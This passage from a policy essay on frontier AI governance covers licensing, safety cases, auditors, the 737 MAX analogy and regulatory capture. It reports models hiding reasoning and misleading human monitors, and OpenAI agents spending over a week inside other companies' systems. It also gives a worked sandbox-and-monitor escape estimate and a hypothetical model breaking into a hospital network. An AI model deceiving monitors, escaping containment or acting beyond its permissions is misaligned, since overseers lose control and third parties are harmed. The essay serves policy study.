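Hastings-Woodhouse would add a dissent channel that has to resolve safety complaints, not just record them. A representative could speak for complainants to keep them anonymous. She also suggests extending whistleblower protection to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

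These measures would help people inside the project, but voters and independent researchers would still have to trust what officials told them. Legislators can force a company to publish its safety tests, as California has done. They could order a government project to publish too, but the officials running it would have a strong argument for secrecy and the power to classify the results.

### Can a government build it well?

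In March 2025 Aguirre estimated that the people and money devoted to advancing AI already equaled those of a dozen Manhattan Projects. A government project would have to match much of that or take it over. Katzke and Futerman add that the strict security needed to keep out spies, such as close surveillance of staff, could deter the best researchers.

Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, objects that officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. In a market, he argues, companies try different ideas and competition shows which ones work. The leaders of the Atomic Energy Commission thought the same about nuclear power, and expected private companies to make it affordable faster than the government could.

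Supporters of a government project can also point to good examples from the history of nuclear technology. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years, with much help from private contractors. Reactors owned by the Atomic Energy Commission showed that nuclear fission could produce electricity when most utilities hesitated because of the cost and risk. But neither program had to compete for staff with companies that could offer researchers a share in a trillion-dollar business.

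Slowness isn't always a disadvantage either, because it would leave more time for safety research if a government project replaced every private developer. If the companies kept going, a slow government project would fall behind, so lack of skill and speed is a much better objection to a project meant to win a race than to one meant to end the race.

A state that referees needs experts too, but far fewer than one that builds. Britain's AISI has shown that a government can hire people able to test leading models. The AEC's experts knew enough to question the Detroit reactor, but they were advising an agency that was trying to promote nuclear power.

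### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government that never trains a frontier model may still badly want to use one. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and in February it labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect military systems from dangerous suppliers.

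A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, so it seems strange to let those executives decide how an army may use a lawful tool. But the dispute shows that a government can use its power to weaken a developer's limits, including one meant to keep people in control of weapons.

An outsider couldn't easily tell whether the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic was a response to a danger or a punishment for defying the Pentagon. The order may have had nothing to do with that dispute, but a regulator loses some of its authority if people have reason to question its motives.

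The government is an investor as well as a customer. BOL News reports that the Trump administration has taken a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. A strict limit on computing power could reduce the value of that stake. Emil Michael of the Pentagon, which was already buying from AI companies, opposes similar stakes in them and said, "We don't want government to get in the middle."

Military customers don't always want weaker safeguards, since a general has good reason to reject a weapon that might ignore orders. But a military that fears a rival's weapons may accept a system it doesn't fully trust, so the officials who buy AI shouldn't also decide whether it is safe.

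### Could the referee abuse its power?

An agency that can forbid any large training run can decide which companies survive. A president could approve a friendly developer's request in a week and delay a critic's for a year. A government could also gain a monopoly on frontier AI without buying any companies, by banning private training and exempting its own laboratories.

Barnett and Scher favor an international halt and expect it to make the risks of losing control, misuse and war low, but even they rate its risk of a lasting bad outcome, such as authoritarian rule, as medium. By their ratings, a halt does no better on this risk than continued private development, though it does better than a national project.

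Abuse of a power to forbid is still easier to correct than abuse of superintelligence. If an agency wrongly blocks a company, a court can overturn the decision or the next government can replace the officials. A leader with exclusive control of superintelligence might be able to ignore the court and cancel the election. But this is a reason to prefer a referee only if the ban also covers the government's own laboratories, since otherwise the government could stop others from building superintelligence while building it itself.

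### If nobody may build it

A strict enough ban, such as the ones in the MIRI draft and Miotti's plan, would stop both companies and governments from building the most powerful systems. The dispute over public or private ownership would then be about what remains legal, such as running existing models or developing less powerful ones. The question of who should build the most powerful systems would return if governments lifted the ban. MIRI suggests a single internationally monitored project for that stage, but whoever captured it would face no rival with a similar system, as with any other single project.

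#### Aguirre's tools

Aguirre would let public and non-profit bodies build AI that people can control, which he calls "Tool AI." Such a system can be very capable, but it must not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A program could qualify even if it designed medicines better than any chemist, because it works in one field. A general assistant could qualify if it needed a person's approval before it acted.

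He would encourage developers to stay within these limits by protecting makers of controllable systems from the strict liability that applies to the most dangerous systems. Public money could then pay for useful work without a race to superintelligence. A public project to build AI tools would also alarm other countries less, and its leaders couldn't use it as easily to seize power.

The limits would be hard to enforce, however. A customer could turn a permitted AI system into a forbidden one by giving a general assistant access to new software and letting it act without approval. A public agency would also have an interest in calling its own product a tool, so it would still need an outside inspector.

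#### Thierer's objection to both roles

Thierer rejects both government ownership and central control because he thinks they would harm competition and free speech. A government that partly owned a popular chatbot could influence how the chatbot answers questions about the government.

Thierer agrees with many supporters of red lines that the state shouldn't build AI, but he would give it much less power to regulate than they want.

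His argument for trial and error is hard to apply to a permanent loss of control, but it is a stronger objection to the public tools Aguirre proposes. If companies can safely compete to build a program that designs medicines, Aguirre would have to explain what a public agency could provide that the companies wouldn't.

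## How should the work be divided between regulators and developers?

A state that only referees still has to decide how much of the refereeing to do itself. It could write a limit and let each company test its own models, or it could send its own staff into the laboratory. Enforcement involves eight tasks, and five common arrangements divide them differently:

| Task | Company self-assessment | Disclosure law | Private auditors under public rules | Government testing | License with a safety case |
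|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the line | Company | Company, in a published framework | Legislature or agency | Legislature or agency | Legislature or regulator |
| Design the tests | Company | Company | Auditor, to a public standard | Government institute | Developer; the regulator can add more |
| Run the tests | Company | Company | Auditor | Government institute | Developer; the regulator repeats some |
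| Prove safety | Nobody has to | Nobody has to, but the company must explain its approach | Company shows that it followed the rules | Nobody has to | Developer |
| Check the proof | Company's own staff | Readers, and prosecutors if they suspect a lie | Auditor | Institute reports what it found | Regulator |
| Decide whether to go ahead | Company | Company | Company, unless the law requires a pass | Company, unless the law gives the government a veto | Regulator |
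| Halt the work later | Company | Company | Company, unless an agency has its own power | Company, unless an agency has its own power | Regulator |
| Pay | Company | Company; taxpayers fund enforcement | Company pays the auditor | Taxpayers | Developer, through fees |

Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 leave nearly all the work to developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the California and EU rules, describes how the company assesses its own models. The framework applies to released models. It applies to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

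A legislature can combine these arrangements, as the FRONTIER Act does with disclosure, private auditors and an emergency power to halt a model. Without such a power, officials have to improvise. In late September Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A judge with no technical staff would then have to decide what counts as a safeguard.

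### How a license would work

To get a license, a developer would submit a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits a safety case to a given context, so a case for a model in a sealed laboratory doesn't cover the same model once it has internet access.

For a large training run, licensing could work like this:

1. The regulator publishes a limit. For example, the chance that a model copies itself out of the company during training must stay below 1 in 10,000.
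2. The developer applies before training starts. It describes the size of the run, what the model will be able to reach and who will monitor it.
3. The developer submits a safety case, with the evidence for each step of the argument.
4. Reviewers with no stake in the project look for holes in it.
5. The regulator reads the raw records and repeats some of the tests.
6. The regulator approves the run, approves it with conditions, or refuses.
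7. The developer must stop if it learns something that breaks the argument.

The developer carries the burden of proof and can't train until it has met it. Under an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, the government carries that burden, so the work continues unless officials prove their case.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make that a model is safe. The developer could show that the model can't cause a catastrophe even if it tries, that the controls around it would stop it, or that it is trustworthy despite being able to do great harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned people's trust. The first argument is the easiest to check, but it gets weaker as models become more capable, so developers will increasingly have to rely on the others.

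Suppose a developer relies on controls and estimates a 1 in 10 chance that the model will seriously try to escape. Its sandbox, a sealed computing environment, stops 99 of every 100 attempts, and its monitors catch 99 of every 100 that get past the sandbox. The chance of an undetected escape is then 1 in 100,000, one tenth of the limit.

A good reviewer would question the multiplication, because a model skilled enough to beat the sandbox may also be good at fooling the monitors. If the monitors catch only half of the attempts that get past the sandbox, the chance of escape rises to 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. The developer could miss this problem if it tests the safeguards separately, because each still performs as well as before against ordinary attempts.

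### When the evidence is inconclusive

It takes many tests to support such numbers. If a sandbox survives 300 independent attacks without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 100 attacks. After only 100 such attacks, the same method shows a failure rate below about 3 in 100, so a developer's claim of 1 in 100 would be neither proved nor disproved. Proving a rate below 1 in 10,000 this way would take about 30,000 attacks without a failure, and the attacks would have to resemble what a real model would try.

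In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases and called a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible. It hoped for a clear argument that others could check, ideally with an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Evidence will often fall short of even that, so the law has to specify whether a developer may proceed when safety is uncertain. A licensing law would make the developer wait, while a disclosure law would let it proceed if it published its doubts.

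A regulator can approve a training run in part or with conditions. For example, it could approve only the first tenth of the run, without internet access, and then require a new review. OpenAI already does something similar internally. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review when a model moves from research to use by employees, and another when it moves to outside customers. The company also now believes that frontier training should be done without live internet access.

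Reviewing a model in stages also helps when the tests are incomplete. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that limited internal use of a long-running model had exposed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. A license covering everything from training to release would have approved the later uses based on tests that missed those failures.

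In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that it is too early to demand rigorous proof, because a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades. He wanted companies to adopt rough rules early and keep improving them, much as they do with their products. He suggested that critics focus less on how rigorous a company's rules are than on how often it revises them and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open.

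That is a good argument for letting test methods change quickly, but a weaker one for letting companies change the limit on risk, because a company can loosen its own rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A regulator could hold the acceptable risk fixed and let developers propose better ways to measure it each month.

It may also be getting harder to check whether models are safe. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that anonymous sources told Axios about advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. If their accounts are accurate, developers are losing one of their main sources of evidence just as they need it for safety cases.

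### OpenAI's two proposals

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the documents it thinks developers should have to prepare before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star." It doubts it can yet make one as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody predicted.

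The guidelines include much of the licensing procedure. Bu, in the Chinese article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, explains how they would work:

- The training team writes the case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
- Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
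- Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.
- Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and the company publishes what it learns from serious incidents.

An automatic pause would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents spent more than a week inside other companies' systems before anyone stopped them. The dissent is also a good idea because it makes someone responsible for finding the kind of error in the escape example above.

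But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and could lose money if the run stops. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff, and he would count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. He considers the list far better than current practice but doubts that it would be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A legislature could adopt most of the procedure by requiring the company to send the case and the dissent to a regulator with its own veto.

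OpenAI's earlier proposal for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026), would not give a regulator that veto. It would have Congress require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

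In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines the plan clause by clause. She argues that an evaluator that can't withhold permission is just a well-funded government test team attached to a disclosure rule. That may be enough for many risks, but neither a published warning nor a lawsuit would undo the harm after a loss of control. The deadline makes this worse because models go through automatically when it passes, so the rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

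She acknowledges that OpenAI's choice keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers. The blueprint would displace US state laws on the same risks, but it depends on tests and auditors that don't exist yet. She warns Congress that if it preempted California's law before CAISI was ready, companies would have neither set of rules to follow.

OpenAI requested mandatory national rules in September. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that these rules would depend on what models can do. But a mandatory test guarantees only that someone tests the model, so the law also has to specify who decides what happens after the test.

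### Auditors, institutes and embedded evaluators

California is preparing a market for private AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for "independent verification organizations," auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. They must be free of the company's control, and the agency can suspend or remove them.

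California's law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. If somebody sues over harm caused by a model, a court may consider an audit that met the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This gives companies a modest reason to pay for one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law has no such commission.

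The second law regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or carries out certain AI audits in California must first join a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version doesn't. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

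Neither law will produce a qualified, registered auditor in time to examine the models companies are training now, but both could be useful if Congress or California later made audits compulsory. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

Government institutes already test models. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, jointly examined versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The institutes tested the models' skills in biology, hacking and software development, and warned that their own time and resources had been limited. Developers give the institutes access by agreement. Neither institute can demand a model or block its release, so a developer that disliked the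 results could release the model anyway and refuse access next time.

Government institutes' main advantage over private testers is access to classified information. An institute can ask weapons scientists whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon, which a company can't easily do alone. Khan points out that agencies would first need security clearances and ways to share the information, which may be harder than collecting it.

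Embedded evaluators would observe the work more closely. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access," with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who attends meetings and reads internal messages might have heard about the agents' message board in May, whereas METR's investigators arrived after the break-in and could only reconstruct what had happened.

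Under these commitments, evaluators can watch the company's safety practices, but nothing in the reported plan lets them stop a run. A company could also withdraw its voluntary invitation after a damaging report. A law could require companies to give evaluators access, protect evaluators from dismissal and let them go straight to the regulator, without giving any evaluator the power to halt a run alone.

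### What happened when the FAA delegated

Anthropic proposed a stricter federal system in June. According to Khan, it would be modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the government could block or reverse releases that failed its tests. The comparison is helpful partly because the FAA leaves much of its work to manufacturers.

When the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, employees whom Boeing selected and paid carried out many of the checks on the agency's behalf. The FAA delegated for practical reasons. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all such work itself. The system also had a good record. US airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025.

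The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. The original version relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered the software before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

A panel with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reviewed how the plane had won approval. It concluded in October 2019 that delegation wasn't unsafe in itself, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without sending the FAA any certification documents that explained the change. Some FAA test pilots and engineers knew about the change, but key certification staff did not.

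The House transportation committee's September 2020 report was harsher. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency. Of the employees in this role who answered a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent reported possible undue pressure.

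Another panel, appointed by the transportation secretary, had reached a milder verdict in January 2020, finding the delegation system sound and recommending improvements. Congress largely took that approach in a December 2020 law, which kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the people doing the work and penalized companies that interfered with them.

The FAA also hesitated to use the powers it had. After the first crash, it estimated in an internal analysis that the planes could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded them only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

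An AI regulator could copy this division of labor and correct some of its faults. Developers could run most tests, as long as the regulator knew enough to choose which ones to repeat. The staff who signed off on the results would need legal protection from their managers. Because a model can gain abilities during training, as MCAS gained power during development, the regulator should specify in each approval which changes require a new review.

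Delegating tests is riskier for AI than for aircraft in one respect. The FAA could compare Boeing's work with decades of engineering standards and accident reports, but AI developers are still inventing many of the tests for loss of control. If they also run those tests and interpret the results, a regulator may have nothing independent to check the results against.

### Capture

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, since an official may hope for a job at a frontier developer or depend on developers to explain how their models work. A legislature can also build a conflict of interest into an agency from the start, as Congress did with the Atomic Energy Commission.

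Measurement is an especially likely route with AI. Khan writes that "whoever defines the RSI [recursive self-improvement] benchmark defines what counts as dangerous." Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop such measurements with developers, using data the developers supply. OpenAI has since proposed that labs use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to judge when a model has reached a shared threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a standards body by early 2027.

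Opponents of regulation can reasonably doubt that an agency would stay independent of companies this rich and knowledgeable. Supporters underestimate the danger if they answer that even a partly captured agency might improve on the present, when companies make nearly all the decisions themselves. Khan warns that an agency running on industry standards would give government credibility to what the industry wanted anyway, and she thinks a more modest body without that authority would do less harm.

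Better design can reduce the risk. Khan would let companies contribute their knowledge, but the agency would write the final standards, publish its methods and let outsiders validate them. She wants officials to stay out of cases involving former employers and to wait before joining a company they regulated. Formal public consultation would let researchers and smaller companies object to a rule before it takes effect.

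It also helps if companies don't choose their own auditors. A regulator could assign auditors, rotate them and pay them from a common fund. Khan questions whether the United States needs private auditors at all, since it has only about five frontier developers. Federal agencies use private assessors for cloud computing services because officials can't check so many services themselves. Government staff could assess five developers, and they would not depend on the companies for fees. Khan accepts that a mixed system may become necessary as the number of models grows.

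### Expertise and the advantage to large firms

A government assessor would have to compete with the companies for staff. Khan says the draft Great American AI Act implied funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. Salaries are a bigger problem than computing power, because running a model for tests costs far less than training it. If 40 specialists cost $1 million each, they would use up 40 percent of the budget.

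But the sum is small compared with the industry. A 1 percent levy on a single developer with $10 billion in revenue would raise $100 million. Congress could set the levy by law, so a company couldn't reduce it by threatening to take its business elsewhere. OpenAI's blueprint suggests faster hiring, competitive pay and temporary government jobs for industry researchers. Those jobs would ease the shortage but make capture more likely, which is a good reason to combine them with the waiting periods Khan recommends.

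Putting the burden of proof on developers also means the regulator needs far fewer people than if it had to prove danger before it could act. The developer then has to write the safety case and pay for the experiments, so the regulator needs only enough experts to find the weak points. It can refuse an application it doesn't understand.

Rules can also protect large companies from new competitors. Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. OpenAI's plan to keep federal agencies from using unevaluated models could add to this protection if only a few established companies had completed the evaluation.

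A high compute threshold partly answers this objection, because a start-up that can pay for such a large training run can also pay for the audit. At the speed used in earlier examples, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, the run would cost about $140 million, so a $5 million audit would add less than 4 percent.

Waiting for a license could hurt a start-up more than paying the fee. A large company can sell its older models in the meantime, but a start-up with only one model may run out of money. The regulator could give applicants a date for its decision, publish example safety cases and pay for some of the required tests. But it shouldn't approve a dangerous model just because the developer is small, since a company's size doesn't affect what an escaped model can do.

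### One model, from plan to incident

Suppose a California company with more than $500 million in annual revenue plans a model called Heron, using 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The table compares a possible licensing law with California's current rules:

| Stage | Who must act under the licensing law | What California requires now |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan:** The company wants to start training | The company submits a safety case; the regulator approves, sets conditions or refuses | The company follows its own published framework |
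| **Training:** A third of the way through, Heron passes a hacking test that the safety case said it would fail | The company pauses and reports the result; the regulator decides whether training can continue | The company decides, under its framework |
| **Internal use:** Staff want Heron to help build its successor | The company submits a new case; an auditor confirms that its monitors work | The company includes any catastrophic risk in its next confidential summary |
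| **Release:** The government institute finds no serious danger but needs three more weeks | The regulator extends the deadline or allows a limited release | The company publishes a report and can release Heron |
| **Incident:** Four months later, a customer's copy of Heron breaks into a hospital network without instructions | The company cuts off access and reports within hours; the regulator suspends the license | The company reports within 15 days if the event meets the law's narrow definition |

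The regulator depends most on the company's honesty during training, because only the company sees the surprising test result at once. Managers might call it a fluke and repeat the test until Heron failed. An embedded evaluator who could see every result would make that harder. The law could also treat deliberate failure to report as a more serious offense than a failed test, so that managers gained nothing by hiding one.

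If Heron could help hospitals find flaws in their software, the three-week extension at the release stage would delay that help. A limited release to security teams could provide some of the benefit while the institute finished its work.

After the incident, the company can act faster than any official if it can still switch Heron off. AP reports that some lawmakers want to require companies to keep a "kill switch." The switch works only on computers the company controls, so if the company wanted to publish Heron's weights, the licensing decision would be the regulator's last reliable chance to prevent a break-in.

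Someone other than the regulator should investigate, because the regulator may have approved a bad safety case. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes separately from the FAA, publishes its findings and can criticize the agency. Congress made the board fully independent through a 1974 law. A similar board for AI would need the power to secure Heron's records on the first day, before the company or its agents could change them.

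The regulator would decide whether Heron could return, and the company would have to submit a new safety case that explained the failure. The hospital could still sue. A court could treat the license the way SB 813 treats an audit, as relevant evidence that doesn't settle the case.
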